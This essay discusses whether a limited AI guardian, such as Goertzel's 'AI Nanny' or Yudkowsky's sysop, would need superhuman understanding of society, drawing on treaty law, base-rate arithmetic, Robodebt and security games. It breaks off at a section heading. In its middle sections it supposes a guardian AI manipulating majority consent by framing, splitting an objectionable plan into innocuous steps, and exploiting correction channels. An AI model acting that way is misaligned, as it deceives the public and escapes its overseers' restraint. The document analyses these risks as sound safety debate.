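# Whether policing the world requires superhuman understanding of human society

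## The limited guardian and the claim about what it must understand

A limited guardian is a powerful AI that only enforces a small set of rules, such as a ban on a dangerous technology, or prevents a few kinds of harm, and otherwise leaves people to run their own affairs. A sovereign is a powerful AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue whatever outcomes it judges to be good. Building a sovereign requires giving it some grasp of what a good world would be like, which nobody knows how to write down, whereas building a guardian seems to require only a list of prohibitions.

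Critics think the guardian's apparent simplicity, which is most of its appeal, is an illusion. People will try to get round the rules, and some of them will be clever or have the help of a government or a rival AI system. To stop them all, the critics argue, a machine would need a deep model of human motives and institutions, perhaps deeper than any human has. If so, even a guardian with a short rulebook would have to be a complex machine, and people who favour it because it looks modest are mistaken.

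### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually concrete description of such a system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He worried about the Singularity, a rapid climb to intelligence far above the human level as each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. He thought that something like it was probably near and that nobody could predict its outcome. The AI Nanny would keep dangerous technology in check until humanity had worked out what sort of Singularity it wanted, and then step down.

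The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with the breadth of human intelligence. Goertzel calls it mildly superhuman, by which he means perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. A system that far ahead would presumably understand people better than they understand each other, whether or not its job required it. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems, online and in the physical world. It would also command a massive force of robots, with connections to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would have an explicit set of goals at the centre of its design and choose the actions it calculated would best achieve them.

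Goertzel lists seven of these preprogrammed goals. The Nanny has strong inhibitions against modifying its goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It must cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. It must stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from carrying out its other goals. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water and housing. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it should stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its instructions.

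This is much more than a list of prohibitions. Abolishing scarcity is closer to a sovereign's work than to a police officer's, and the Nanny could hardly respect the majority's objections without some human model. A human model here means anything in the system that lets it predict what people will do, believe, want or approve of. A purer guardian, which drops the welfare goal and keeps the ban, is harder to settle. If even that guardian needs a deep human model, the Nanny certainly does too.

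Goertzel argues from five premises. The first is that halting technological progress is not practicable. The second is that as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. The third is that people will become less able to monitor what others are developing and to prevent disasters. The fourth is that a nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that is very likely to bring about a good Singularity outright. The fifth is that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable, which is why the Nanny would operate only for a limited term. He treats the fifth premise as a value judgement and the other four as likely but uncertain matters of fact. The journal version of the proposal, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allowed for a nanny that would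 forestall the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise.

Goertzel's argument depends mostly on the premise that a nanny is much easier to build than a Friendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used that term, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, for an advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, even as it improves itself. A Friendly AI has to keep its goals intact while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent. Goertzel saw difficult philosophical and technical problems there, and he thought the uncertainty in making anything so much smarter than its makers was almost surely irreducible. The Nanny does not rewrite itself and stays comparatively near the human level, so he thought building it was "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project.

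He conceded that some AGI designs might be harder to turn into a nanny than others. He expected little trouble with systems whose programmers state their goals explicitly, such as the kind of architecture he was working on. But he thought the problem might be serious for an AGI that closely emulated the human brain and whose designers only weakly understood how it worked. The large neural networks of 2026 look more like the second case in this respect, since training shapes their behaviour and programmers don't write out their goals. His reassurance therefore covers fewer of the systems people are now likely to build.

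The defence of the premise also leaves out the difficulty of policing billions of people. Goertzel compares two machines by how hard it is to keep their goals stable. Yet his own example of the danger is a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who team up with terrorists, and a guardian would have to catch them.

### The sysop

The idea of a machine that enforces a minimum and leaves the rest alone was at least ten years old by 2011. In 2001 Yudkowsky had described what he called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. A single superintelligence would serve as the operating system of the solar system. A person who disliked interference could do anything with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, the attempt would fail, as an illegal operation does on a computer. Yudkowsky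 offered the scenario to show that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", and thought it too human to be a real forecast.

Yudkowsky's case for a single enforcer, the sysop, began from the observation that one aggressor is enough to start a war. Suppose that each advanced AI became the seed of its own independent community, with its own idea of what is good. Most might be decent, but sooner or later one AI would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. If defence ultimately beats offence, the protected communities would survive, but he argued that this would be worse, because some ruling class could create and torture countless victims behind defences that nobody could break. The sysop would prevent both outcomes. It would even stop anyone on Earth from creating an AI capable of torment on a home computer, which would require considerable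 ability to recognise what it was observing.

The sysop plainly resembles the AI Nanny, but the order of events is different. For Yudkowsky, a successful Friendly AI comes first, and that AI, not its programmers, decides whether a sysop is a good idea. He also ruled out safety measures that rely on an AI's limited intelligence, because he thought they might work well for a while but would fail utterly in the long term. Goertzel wants to build the guardian first, with its intelligence capped, and then develop Friendly AI at leisure.

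### Is a nanny easier than Friendly AI?

David Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, brought the proposal to LessWrong, a web forum popular with Yudkowsky's readers. Vladimir Nesov replied there that an AI Nanny seemed "even harder than FAI" (Friendly AI). His reason, given in a parenthesis, was that the usual arguments apply with similar strength to a nanny, and its builders are asking for a specific wish on top. He seems to mean that any very powerful system, including a nanny, will pursue the goals it actually has, which may differ from the ones its makers meant. The makers of a Friendly AI can at least leave it to work out which arrangement would be best for people, whereas a nanny's makers have already chosen the arrangement and need the machine to deliver exactly that. The argument is very short, and it shows more convincingly that a nanny is as hard to build as Friendly AI than that it is harder,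 since a specific wish might also be a simpler one.

Another commenter under Althaus's post, jimrandomh, was more sympathetic to the idea. He thought capping an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard for a limited period during development and testing. But he thought building a capped AI with full control of the world would still involve most of the difficulty of building a Friendly AI. Even if the AI never edits its goals, their meaning can drift as the world changes and the definitions it uses to interpret the world change too. The 200-year term makes this worse. After a century of gene therapy, a ban on "artificial organisms" would no longer mean what it meant to the people who wrote it.

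In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that even if a nanny is feasible, it is certainly much more difficult to build than a regular AI at the same level of intelligence, *n*. By the time somebody finishes the nanny, somebody else will probably have built a regular AI at level *n* + 1, making the nanny obsolete. An enormous coordinated effort, with resources far beyond any competitor's, might avoid this. Chalmers doubted that such coordination was feasible, and he feared that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. His objection is compatible with the premise that a nanny is easier to build than Friendly AI, because even a much easier nanny could take longer to build than an AI without safeguards.

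*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, challenges the premise itself. It suggests that a nanny may be "FAI-complete", because building one may require solving all the problems that Friendly AI poses. The term is modeled on "AI-complete", a label for problems as hard as building general AI. LessWrong's wiki entry *Fai-Complete* gives a less guarded definition, which covers any problem whose solution would amount to building a Friendly AI. The entry also applies the label to other designs that look modest, such as an oracle AI that only answers questions. If the oracle can correctly answer "What should I do?", its builders have already solved the problem they hoped to avoid.

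That phrase can express two different claims, which were separated in an exchange that ChrisHallquist (2012) started with *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*. Muehlhauser commented that a nanny may be FAI-complete and "is thus really full-blown Friendly AI". ChrisHallquist answered that the "thus" does not follow. The first claim is that whoever can build a nanny can build Friendly AI. The second is that whoever has built a nanny has already built Friendly AI. The second claim entails the first, but not the reverse. For example, a team might need a complete theory of how to give a machine stable and beneficial goals before it could build a safe guardian. It might work out the theory, use it to install a few prohibitions, and stop. The team could have built a Friendly AI with an open-ended mandate to help people, but its guardian would only enforce those prohibitions.

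The weaker claim, about what the builders can do, is enough to defeat Goertzel's premise, because he needs the nanny to be the easier project. The stronger claim would rule out a limited guardian as a separate kind of machine. It is also harder to assess, because it depends on what "Friendly AI" means. If the term covers any powerful AI that is safe and does some good, a working nanny qualifies almost by definition. Little follows from either claim about what the finished machine would need to know about people. A team could find a guardian's goals very hard to specify even if the guardian, once built, needed to know very little about human society.

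### The argument from policing

The claim about human society starts from the work a guardian does. It has no single canonical text. People tend to make it in passing, as an objection to this or that proposal, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. Anyone who enforces a rule against people who want to break it faces adversaries, and adversaries adapt.
2. To beat adversaries who adapt, an enforcer has to predict what they will do.
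3. To predict what people will do, an enforcer needs a model of their motives and of the institutions they act through.
4. An enforcer responsible for the whole world needs that model to be better than any human's.
5. Therefore a limited guardian needs a superhuman understanding of human society.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. If nobody would ever try to build the forbidden technology, nobody would need a guardian.

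Premise 2 is more open to doubt. The sysop does not have to guess who wants a laser, because it controls the matter from which anyone would make one. Whoever designs those controls would still need to know something about how people might get around them. Oscar Cunningham made a related point in a comment on Althaus's post, arguing that with control of all those robots, factories and vehicles, one would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good. Physical control may replace some foresight, but how much is an open question, and control on that scale is alarming for other reasons.

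As for premise 3, many predictions succeed without any knowledge of motives. An insurer can forecast next year's road accidents without knowing why any particular driver was in a hurry. The forecast works because drivers are not trying to falsify it. An offender who knows that a guardian is watching for a certain pattern has a reason to break it, and past behaviour is then a poor guide unless the guardian has some idea of what the offender wants. So the premise is stronger for opponents who plan around the guardian than for people who are not trying to evade prediction.

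"Superhuman" has two meanings in premise 4. One is depth, which means understanding a given person or organisation better than any human could. The other is breadth, which means applying ordinary human understanding to billions of people at once without tiring or losing track. No human has that breadth, but it is much less mysterious than superhuman depth. Existing police forces function with human understanding, though they leave many crimes unsolved. A guardian against technologies that could end civilisation may fail by missing a single offender, so Yudkowsky's deck of cards gives the premise some support. This is a good reason to require breadth and reliability. It is a reason to require depth only if some offenders would evade any number of competent human detectives, and the reconstructed argument includes no support for the assumption that such offenders exist.

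### Two conclusions from one claim

People who accept the argument draw opposite lessons from it. The pessimists among them conclude that a limited guardian is no simpler or safer than a sovereign, because a machine that models people well enough to defeat every conspiracy could also deceive and manipulate them, and an error in its goals would be as dangerous as an error in a sovereign's. They also assume that a system's danger depends much more on what it can do than on how narrow its instructions are, which is not part of the five steps.

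On the optimistic view, such a guardian would understand people well enough to be worth trusting. It would know what its rules were meant to achieve and notice when following them literally defeated that purpose. Yudkowsky expressed a similar hope in 2001. He wrote that people have complicated inner machinery for judging what counts as friendly behaviour, and that if an AI could fully understand that complexity, its design might need no compromises. In Big Think's *The biggest A.I. risks*, Goertzel said that nobody can guarantee what a superintelligent AI will do. His best guess was that people should raise a young AGI much as they raise a child, with compassion and love, and bring it up to understand human values fully. Neither man relied on understanding alone, since Goertzel also asks for compassion and most of Yudkowsky's book is about the design of an AI's goals.

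The usual reply to the optimist is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2013) argues that this is because a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A guardian could therefore know precisely what people value and use that knowledge only to predict how they will resist.

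Much of this dispute depends on the word "understand", which covers several abilities, and a guardian could have one without the others. Suppose a biologist is assembling a machine that the guardian's rules forbid. The guardian can predict her behaviour if it can tell from purchase records and past habits that she will probably order the last component next week. It understands her reasons if it also knows that she wants to make a vaccine, thinks the ban is a mistake, and would stop at once if somebody offered her a legal route. This knowledge helps when circumstances change and her old habits no longer predict what she will do. But the guardian cares about the outcome only if what it tries to bring about depends on whether she gets her vaccine, or whether an innocent colleague takes the blame.

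In the standard picture of an artificial agent, a world model predicts what follows from each action, and a utility function gives each outcome a number so that the agent can rank outcomes. Prediction and the grasp of reasons belong to the world model, and caring belongs to the utility function, though real systems may not divide so neatly. If the five-step argument from policing is sound, a guardian must be able to predict a great deal and probably needs some grasp of reasons, but the argument does not show that it would care about the biologist.

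How well a guardian must predict people's behaviour and understand their reasons depends on the task. It has to recognise violations, which means telling a forbidden weapons laboratory from a permitted vaccine laboratory with the same equipment. It has to predict what offenders will do when they know they are being watched. It has to keep everyone else's cooperation, since people who regard it as a tyrant will hide things from it and sabotage its robots. It also has to restrain rival AI systems. Goertzel trusts the Nanny's superior intelligence to do this, but a model of human motives might help very little against AI systems, except in finding the people who are building them.

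## Telling a violation from permitted conduct

A guardian cannot enforce a rule until it can tell when somebody has broken it. It has to find out what people did, for instance that a laboratory bought a fermenter and a freeze-dryer, and then decide whether the rule forbids it. Cameras and sensors help it find out what people did. How much they help it decide depends on the wording of the rule, and some wordings require far more knowledge of people than others.

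### From kilograms to states of mind

The simplest rules set a physical threshold. Suppose the guardian forbids anyone without a licence to hold more than a kilogram of highly enriched uranium, or to run more than a certain number of AI chips in one cluster. It needs instruments to identify and weigh uranium, or a way to count chips, but it doesn't need to know why the owner wants them. Offenders will try to hide the uranium, and finding it may take a lot of cunning, but once it is found, a physicist can tell whether it exceeds the limit without knowing whose it is.

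Violations are harder to identify when a rule depends on purpose. The best-known example of such a rule is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War, but it also disinfects drinking water, so a simple list of banned chemicals would either prohibit a common water treatment or leave a known weapon legal. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, explains that the definition instead covers every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless the owner intends it for a purpose that the treaty permits. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies even to chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

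Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW reproduces in full, permits the use of chemicals for industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, and military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. It also permits law enforcement, so police may use tear gas on rioters at home, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the treaty. Even a sensor that identified tear gas perfectly could not distinguish the two uses. The guardian would have to know who fired the canister, at whom, and whether there was a war on. Those are facts about institutions that anyone who follows the news can usually supply.

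An inspector can infer much about an owner's purpose from physical evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its claimed peaceful use. An inspector who knows how much chlorine a town needs can see that a waterworks with a hundred times as much should have to explain the excess. This takes knowledge of water treatment, which ordinary human experts have. The method fails when a quantity suited to peaceful use is also dangerous. A few milligrams of VX, a nerve agent, can kill a person, so even a small sample for antidote research would be more than enough for a murder. In such cases, the inspector has to look at the people in the laboratory as well as the chemicals they keep.

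Criminal law often goes further and makes guilt depend on a state of mind. A driver who kills a pedestrian may have meant to do it, may have known the risk and not cared, or may have looked away for a second. The car and the injuries could be the same in every case, but the law treats the drivers very differently. Courts infer the driver's state of mind from quarrels, messages, earlier threats and what the driver did next. Jurors need no special training for this. They rely on an ordinary sense of how people behave when they want something, though they do make mistakes. A guardian with worldwide surveillance would have much more evidence than any jury, and it is not obvious that it would also need a deeper understanding of drivers.

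### What a strong majority would oppose

The rule about majority opinion demands the most understanding of any on Goertzel's list. It restrains the Nanny itself rather than the people it watches. Goertzel wants the Nanny to be very reluctant to act when a large majority would object to the result if they "knew about the action in advance". To follow the rule, the Nanny has to predict how billions of people would react to actions that most of them will never hear about.

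It also has to decide what "knew about the action" means. Suppose the Nanny plans to shut a factory tonight. People who know only that may object. They may change their minds if they learn that the factory could make nerve gas, and change them again if they learn that the Nanny is only 60 percent sure of this. The majority's opinion depends on how much people are told, and Goertzel's sketch doesn't specify how much that should be.

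This rule seems the most likely to require superhuman understanding. But a guardian could avoid most of the prediction by asking people what they think. A random sample of a thousand people is enough to estimate majority opinion to within about three percentage points. The guardian would need only a fairly modest model of humans to brief the sample and count the votes, although somebody would still have to write the briefing. It couldn't do this in an emergency or before a raid that depends on surprise.

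jimrandomh's objection is strongest against the briefing. In his comment on Althaus's post, he argued that "whether humans object depends more on how an action is presented", and on subtle factors that the AI could manipulate, than on the action itself. An AI that controls the description can therefore get the answer that serves its goals. It could do this without malice. Goertzel's Nanny chooses whatever actions it calculates will best achieve its goals, and the inhibition rules out some useful ones. The Nanny could make those actions permissible again by describing them in a way that turns opposition into consent.

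He also pointed to actions too complex for people to understand. Nobody objects to a plan they can't follow, so a rule against actions people would oppose permits it. Requiring the majority's informed approval instead would force the Nanny to give up every complicated plan, including the good ones. He thought it quite likely that most people would come to trust the AI so much that they objected to nothing, in which case the original rule would no longer restrain it.

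Another loophole is that an AI can divide a highly objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces. Suppose the Nanny wants to empty a city whose residents would never agree to leave. It closes a bus line, moves a hospital, and lets a bridge fall out of repair, giving a sensible reason each time. Most people wouldn't strongly object to any single step. Goertzel might reply that his rule refers to the result of an action, and that the result here is an empty city. That is a fair reading, and the Nanny could apply the rule to its whole plan because it knows what the plan is. But each step also has a small result of its own, and a system with a reason to judge each step separately could do so.

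The people a guardian polices can use the same trick, and in that case the guardian does not know the plan. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this. Some chemical munitions keep two ingredients apart until use, and the treaty counts each component as a chemical weapon whether or not anyone has assembled the whole. This closes the legal loophole, but to enforce the rule, an inspector still has to recognise an ordinary-looking ingredient as part of a weapon by working out what it is for.

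Goertzel's remaining protection against misread rules is that the Nanny is open to suggestions from thoughtful people. This looked like a security hole to jimrandomh, because it is very hard to build a machine that accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones. He thought it might work if the suggestions came only from a few exceptionally good and trustworthy thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values into extreme old age. Goertzel calls stating the goals precisely a tough problem "without a perfect solution", and recommends getting a feel for how the Nanny behaves before giving it too much power.

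### The arithmetic of rare offences

Even with a clear rule, a guardian that watches everybody can flag far more innocent people than violators when violations are rare. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, or one in a million, are breaking the rule. Suppose also that the guardian's test flags 99 percent of violators and only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which would be very good for a test of this kind. It would flag 7,920 violators and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for every violator.

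The general formula comes from Bayes's theorem. If *p* is the share of people who are violators, *d* the share of violators the test flags, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then the probability that a flagged person is a violator is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers above, the result is just under 0.1 percent. When *p* is tiny, it depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. The table shows how it changes when the guardian improves different parts of the system.

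| Change to the system | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,920 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| Detection rises to 100 percent | 8,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| False alarms fall to one in a million | 7,920 | 8,000 | 1 |
| A second, independent test, equally accurate, of everyone flagged | 7,841 | 8,000 | 1 |
| The original test, applied only to a million people who include all the violators | 7,920 | 992 | 0.13 |

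Catching every violator hardly changes the ratio. Adding a second test lets another 79 violators go but improves the ratio a thousandfold, though only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Whether they do depends on why the first test went wrong.

Some false alarms are errors of measurement. A radiation detector can go off because of a load of bananas or a patient returning from a hospital scan. A better detector, or a second one that works on a different principle, can clear most of these alarms without anyone having to ask people what they intended.

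Other false alarms are correct about the physical facts. A flagged laboratory may really have a fermenter, a freeze-dryer and bacteria, but use them to make a vaccine. If a weapons laboratory would have the same equipment, the guardian can't tell the two apart with more or sharper pictures of it. It has to look for something that differs between them, such as who pays for the work, where the product goes, whether the staff publish, and what they said to each other when they ordered the machines. Words pose the same problem. On a forum that bans threats, an accurate record of "I'm going to kill you" may not show whether it is a threat, a joke between friends or a line from a film.

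Most of this evidence is context, and much of it can be interpreted without understanding anyone's motives. Delivery records, for example, show where a vaccine went. Motive matters when the context also matches that of permitted work, as when a scientist at a respectable institute, with a genuine grant and vaccine project, secretly keeps some of the bacteria for herself. Cases like hers should be a small fraction of the 8 million, but they could easily be a large fraction of the 8,000, since a careful offender would choose to look legitimate.

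When critics told Goertzel that the Nanny might fail to recognise a dangerous new technology, he asked them to imagine a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison addresses the supervisor's intelligence but not the number of individuals she has to supervise. If her evidence is the same for the innocent and the guilty, greater intelligence will not help her tell them apart, and she will need more evidence. A competent human investigator could clear most of the 8 million people who need checking, but at a week each the job would take about 160,000 working years, and the guardian might have to start again after the next round of screening. This is a strong argument that the guardian must be able to investigate many people at once, but a much weaker argument that it must understand any one of them better than a good detective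 would.

If nobody can break the rule without some scarce piece of equipment, the guardian can ignore everyone who has no access to it. In the last row of the table, the guardian screens a million people instead of 8 billion. This produces fewer than a thousand false alarms, with about eight violators flagged for each.

### Robodebt

The harm a flag does to an innocent person depends on what the enforcer does next. An inspector's visit is a nuisance. But between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated system that treated flagged people as owing a debt unless they could show otherwise.

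The system, which Australians called Robodebt, looked for people who had received too much in social security. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The system took income figures from the tax office and divided them evenly across the fortnights of the period under review. It then compared the result with the earnings the person had reported at the time and treated a mismatch as a sign of overpayment.

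If a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit, her annual income is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight averaged over the year. The robodebt system therefore credits her with A$500 in every fortnight when she was out of work and correctly reported no earnings. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for a later royal commission, wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

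Once the system had found a mismatch, the person had to explain it. If she did not provide enough information, the department decided that she owed the money. It could then take repayments from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. Justice Beach (2026) recorded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. He also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

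The court figures measure how many people the government pursued without adequate grounds, which is different from a false-alarm rate and in some ways more serious. A debt was unlawful if the department had calculated it only by averaging, even if the person did owe money. Proper calculations showed that some people owed as much as the government had taken or more, while others owed less or nothing.

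The rarity of real offences also played a part here. According to passages of the royal commission's report reposted by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, the department had already been reviewing about 20,000 mismatched files for each year, and those had probably yielded most of the overpayments. If so, an automated search through the remaining files was bound to find fewer overpayments among its mismatches. The same passages describe internal legal advice that seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. The department needed that conclusion to charge a penalty, and it relied on the averaging calculation alone to reach it. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

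The program had no model of how casual workers earn their living, but the people around it understood this, so a lack of understanding does not explain the failure. Late in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the department to look at actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. A tribunal then rejected averaging in numerous decisions, but the scheme continued.

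The law also set a sensible test, actual income in each fortnight, which would have cleared the student. The department replaced it with a figure that was easier to compute. The substitute was bad, but it did so much harm because the government kept using it after its own lawyers and a tribunal had pointed out the mistake. Indifference to error explains more of Robodebt than ignorance does. A program with an excellent model of casual work would have helped only if someone had let it stop the letters.

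The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) largely fit this diagnosis. Where government automates decisions, the commission wanted the people affected to have a clear path to review, and departments to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also wanted the agency to stop recovering a debt while the person was disputing it, unless the law expressly allowed otherwise, and to have a system for telling senior officials about important tribunal rulings. Some of the 57 recommendations call for a better understanding of the people on benefits, for example by consulting frontline staff and advocacy groups, but more of them are meant to ensure that somebody who has to act on a mistake hears about it. A guardian could adopt many of these measures,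 though an appeal that takes months would be of little use to either side if the suspected offence involved a plague.

### How Australia judged its officials' intent

Robodebt also shows what it takes to establish a state of mind, in this case whether the officials who ran the scheme knew it was unlawful. In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the system was unlawful. The Federal Court of Australia's summary includes the saying that one should usually assume a stuff-up rather than a conspiracy.

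The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. The claimants used them to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, a claimant has to show, among other things, that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that the official also knew it would cause harm or was recklessly indifferent to whether it would. In June 2026 Beach set aside the orders approving the earlier settlement and approved a new one of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million. No court ever tried the misfeasance claim, and Beach remarked that misfeasance is not easy to prove.

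Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that one of the two intentionally misled officials of another department while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared.

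The case for misfeasance became stronger between 2021 and 2026 because the claimants obtained the documents, not because anyone came to understand civil servants better. This suggests that a guardian with access to everyone's records could often judge intent with no more than human understanding. But it could take a lot of work. The commission's report on those six people runs to 445 pages, and a guardian that needed even one page for each innocent person in the earlier example would have to write 8 million pages.

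### Can a guardian keep to physical thresholds?

An alternative is for the guardian to enforce numerical limits on listed materials and machines, without considering purposes, intentions or hypothetical majorities. It would then need hardly any model of humans to recognise a violation. People would know in advance what it forbade, and outsiders could check its findings with their own instruments. Its false alarms would all be measurement errors, which better sensors can reduce. It would also have less room to stretch a rule, since quantities are harder to reinterpret than purposes.

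The Chemical Weapons Convention uses many thresholds. Its Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons, and a site that produces more than 100 grams of these in a year must declare it. No country may possess more than a tonne of them. Article II's definition of a weapons production facility exempts plants that can make less than a tonne of certain chemicals a year, and plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 percent of the output. It also specifies how to calculate a plant's capacity. But these limits mostly determine where inspectors look and what owners must declare. The definition of a chemical weapon still depends on purpose, because the drafters expected somebody to make a weapon out of a chemical that was not on the lists.

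A guardian that only checks quantities against a limit will miss that person. It will also miss a group that keeps each of its sites just below the limit, unless it knows who is working with whom and adds their sites together. Some harms have no useful physical threshold. A sample of a contagious virus too small to weigh can start an epidemic, and a fraud or a coup may need no equipment beyond a telephone.

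If the guardian set its limits very low to be safe, it would forbid a great deal of harmless activity. A limit on fermenters strict enough to stop every weapons laboratory would also stop most vaccine laboratories and a fair number of breweries. Licences could exempt legitimate users, but whoever issued them would still have to judge what each applicant wanted the equipment for. This would move the judgement from the guardian to a licensing office, which may be an improvement if people run the office.

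Goertzel's premise that new technology lets people do more damage with fewer resources makes the difficulty worse over time. If he is right, a limit that is safe today will be too high in twenty years, and the guardian will have to keep lowering it. Each reduction puts more ordinary people above the limit, so violators become a smaller share of the people it has to examine and more of its alarms are false. Thresholds work best for a technology like the uranium bomb, which needs a large amount of a rare material that hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own. They work less well for synthetic biology, which worried Goertzel at least as much, because the dangerous quantity is tiny and the same equipment makes medicines.

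## Outguessing people who try to evade the rules

A guardian that can recognise a violation still has to be looking in the right place when one happens. Offenders know this and will go wherever they think it isn't looking. According to the argument from policing, the guardian therefore has to predict where they will go, which requires a model of their minds.

Rock, paper, scissors gives a reason to doubt that enforcers must outguess evaders. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even on average against anyone, even an opponent who has studied her for years, because she has no habits for him to exploit, though she also gives up the chance to exploit his. Game theorists have applied the same idea to protecting airports, harbours and wildlife parks. They have also run experiments to measure how much a defender gains by modelling the attacker.

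### Security games

In a security game, a defender with a limited number of guards faces an attacker who chooses one target. The defender can't guard every target all the time, so she sets a coverage probability for each, the chance that a guard will be there when the attacker arrives. With three guards and eight airport terminals, the eight probabilities can add up to at most three.

Each target has four payoffs. If the attacker finds a guard there, the defender gets a reward *R* and he gets a penalty *p*. If he finds no guard, she gets a penalty *P* and he gets a reward *r*. Penalties are negative numbers. When the coverage probability is *x*, an attack on the target gives the defender an expected payoff of

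*xR* + (1 − *x*)*P*

and gives the attacker

*xp* + (1 − *x*)*r*.

The defender commits to her probabilities first, and the attacker observes them before he chooses a target, an order of play economists call Stackelberg. He knows how often each terminal has a guard, but not where the guards are today. Pita, John and colleagues defend this assumption in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* by arguing that a real attacker can watch a site at length before he strikes. The assumption also suits a guardian whose methods are public.

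### A guarantee without psychology

Suppose one patrol guards two sites. The defender loses 3 if an attack succeeds at the first site and 1 if it succeeds at the second. She loses nothing if the patrol is at the site attacked. The attacker gains exactly what she loses, so the game is zero-sum.

If the patrol is at the first site with probability *x*, the defender loses an average of 3(1 − *x*) from an attack there and *x* from an attack on the second site. Raising *x* reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens when 3(1 − *x*) = *x*, so the patrol should spend 75 percent of its time at the first site. The defender then loses 0.75 on average, whichever site the attacker chooses.

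This is her minimax strategy, which minimises her worst possible expected loss. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, reach a similar rule for a defender who divides a budget between two sites. She should equalise the expected losses, unless one site would still have the higher expected loss even if it got the whole budget.

The guarantee holds whether the attacker plans skillfully or chooses at random. It holds even if he has read the plan, provided he can't predict where the random draw will send the patrol tonight. Adapting doesn't help him, because both sites always offer him the same expected gain. De Nittis and Trovò (2018) note in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* that in zero-sum games, minimax is also the defender's best commitment against a perfectly rational attacker. A psychological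 model would not improve the defender's expected result against such an attacker.

She can do better if the attackers make mistakes. Suppose they choose between the sites at random. The patrol should then stay at the first site all the time. Half the attacks will hit the guarded site and cause no loss, and the other half will cause a loss of 1 each, for an average loss of 0.5. But if the attackers are rational, they will all go to the second site, and she will lose 1. Compared with minimax, relying on her model of human behaviour lowers her average loss by 0.25 if the model is right and raises it by 0.25 if it is wrong. If those are the only two possibilities, she should rely on the model only when she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong.

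A second patrol would let her guard both sites and lose nothing, whatever the attackers were thinking. Prediction helps stretch scarce resources, so a guardian with Goertzel's massive force of robots would need it less than a police force does. But minimax only limits the average loss. If the attack on the first site is the release of a plague, a guardian can't accept a one-in-four chance that the patrol is elsewhere. It needs enough patrols to cover every site that dangerous, or a way of knowing where the attack will come.

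### Models of people who make mistakes

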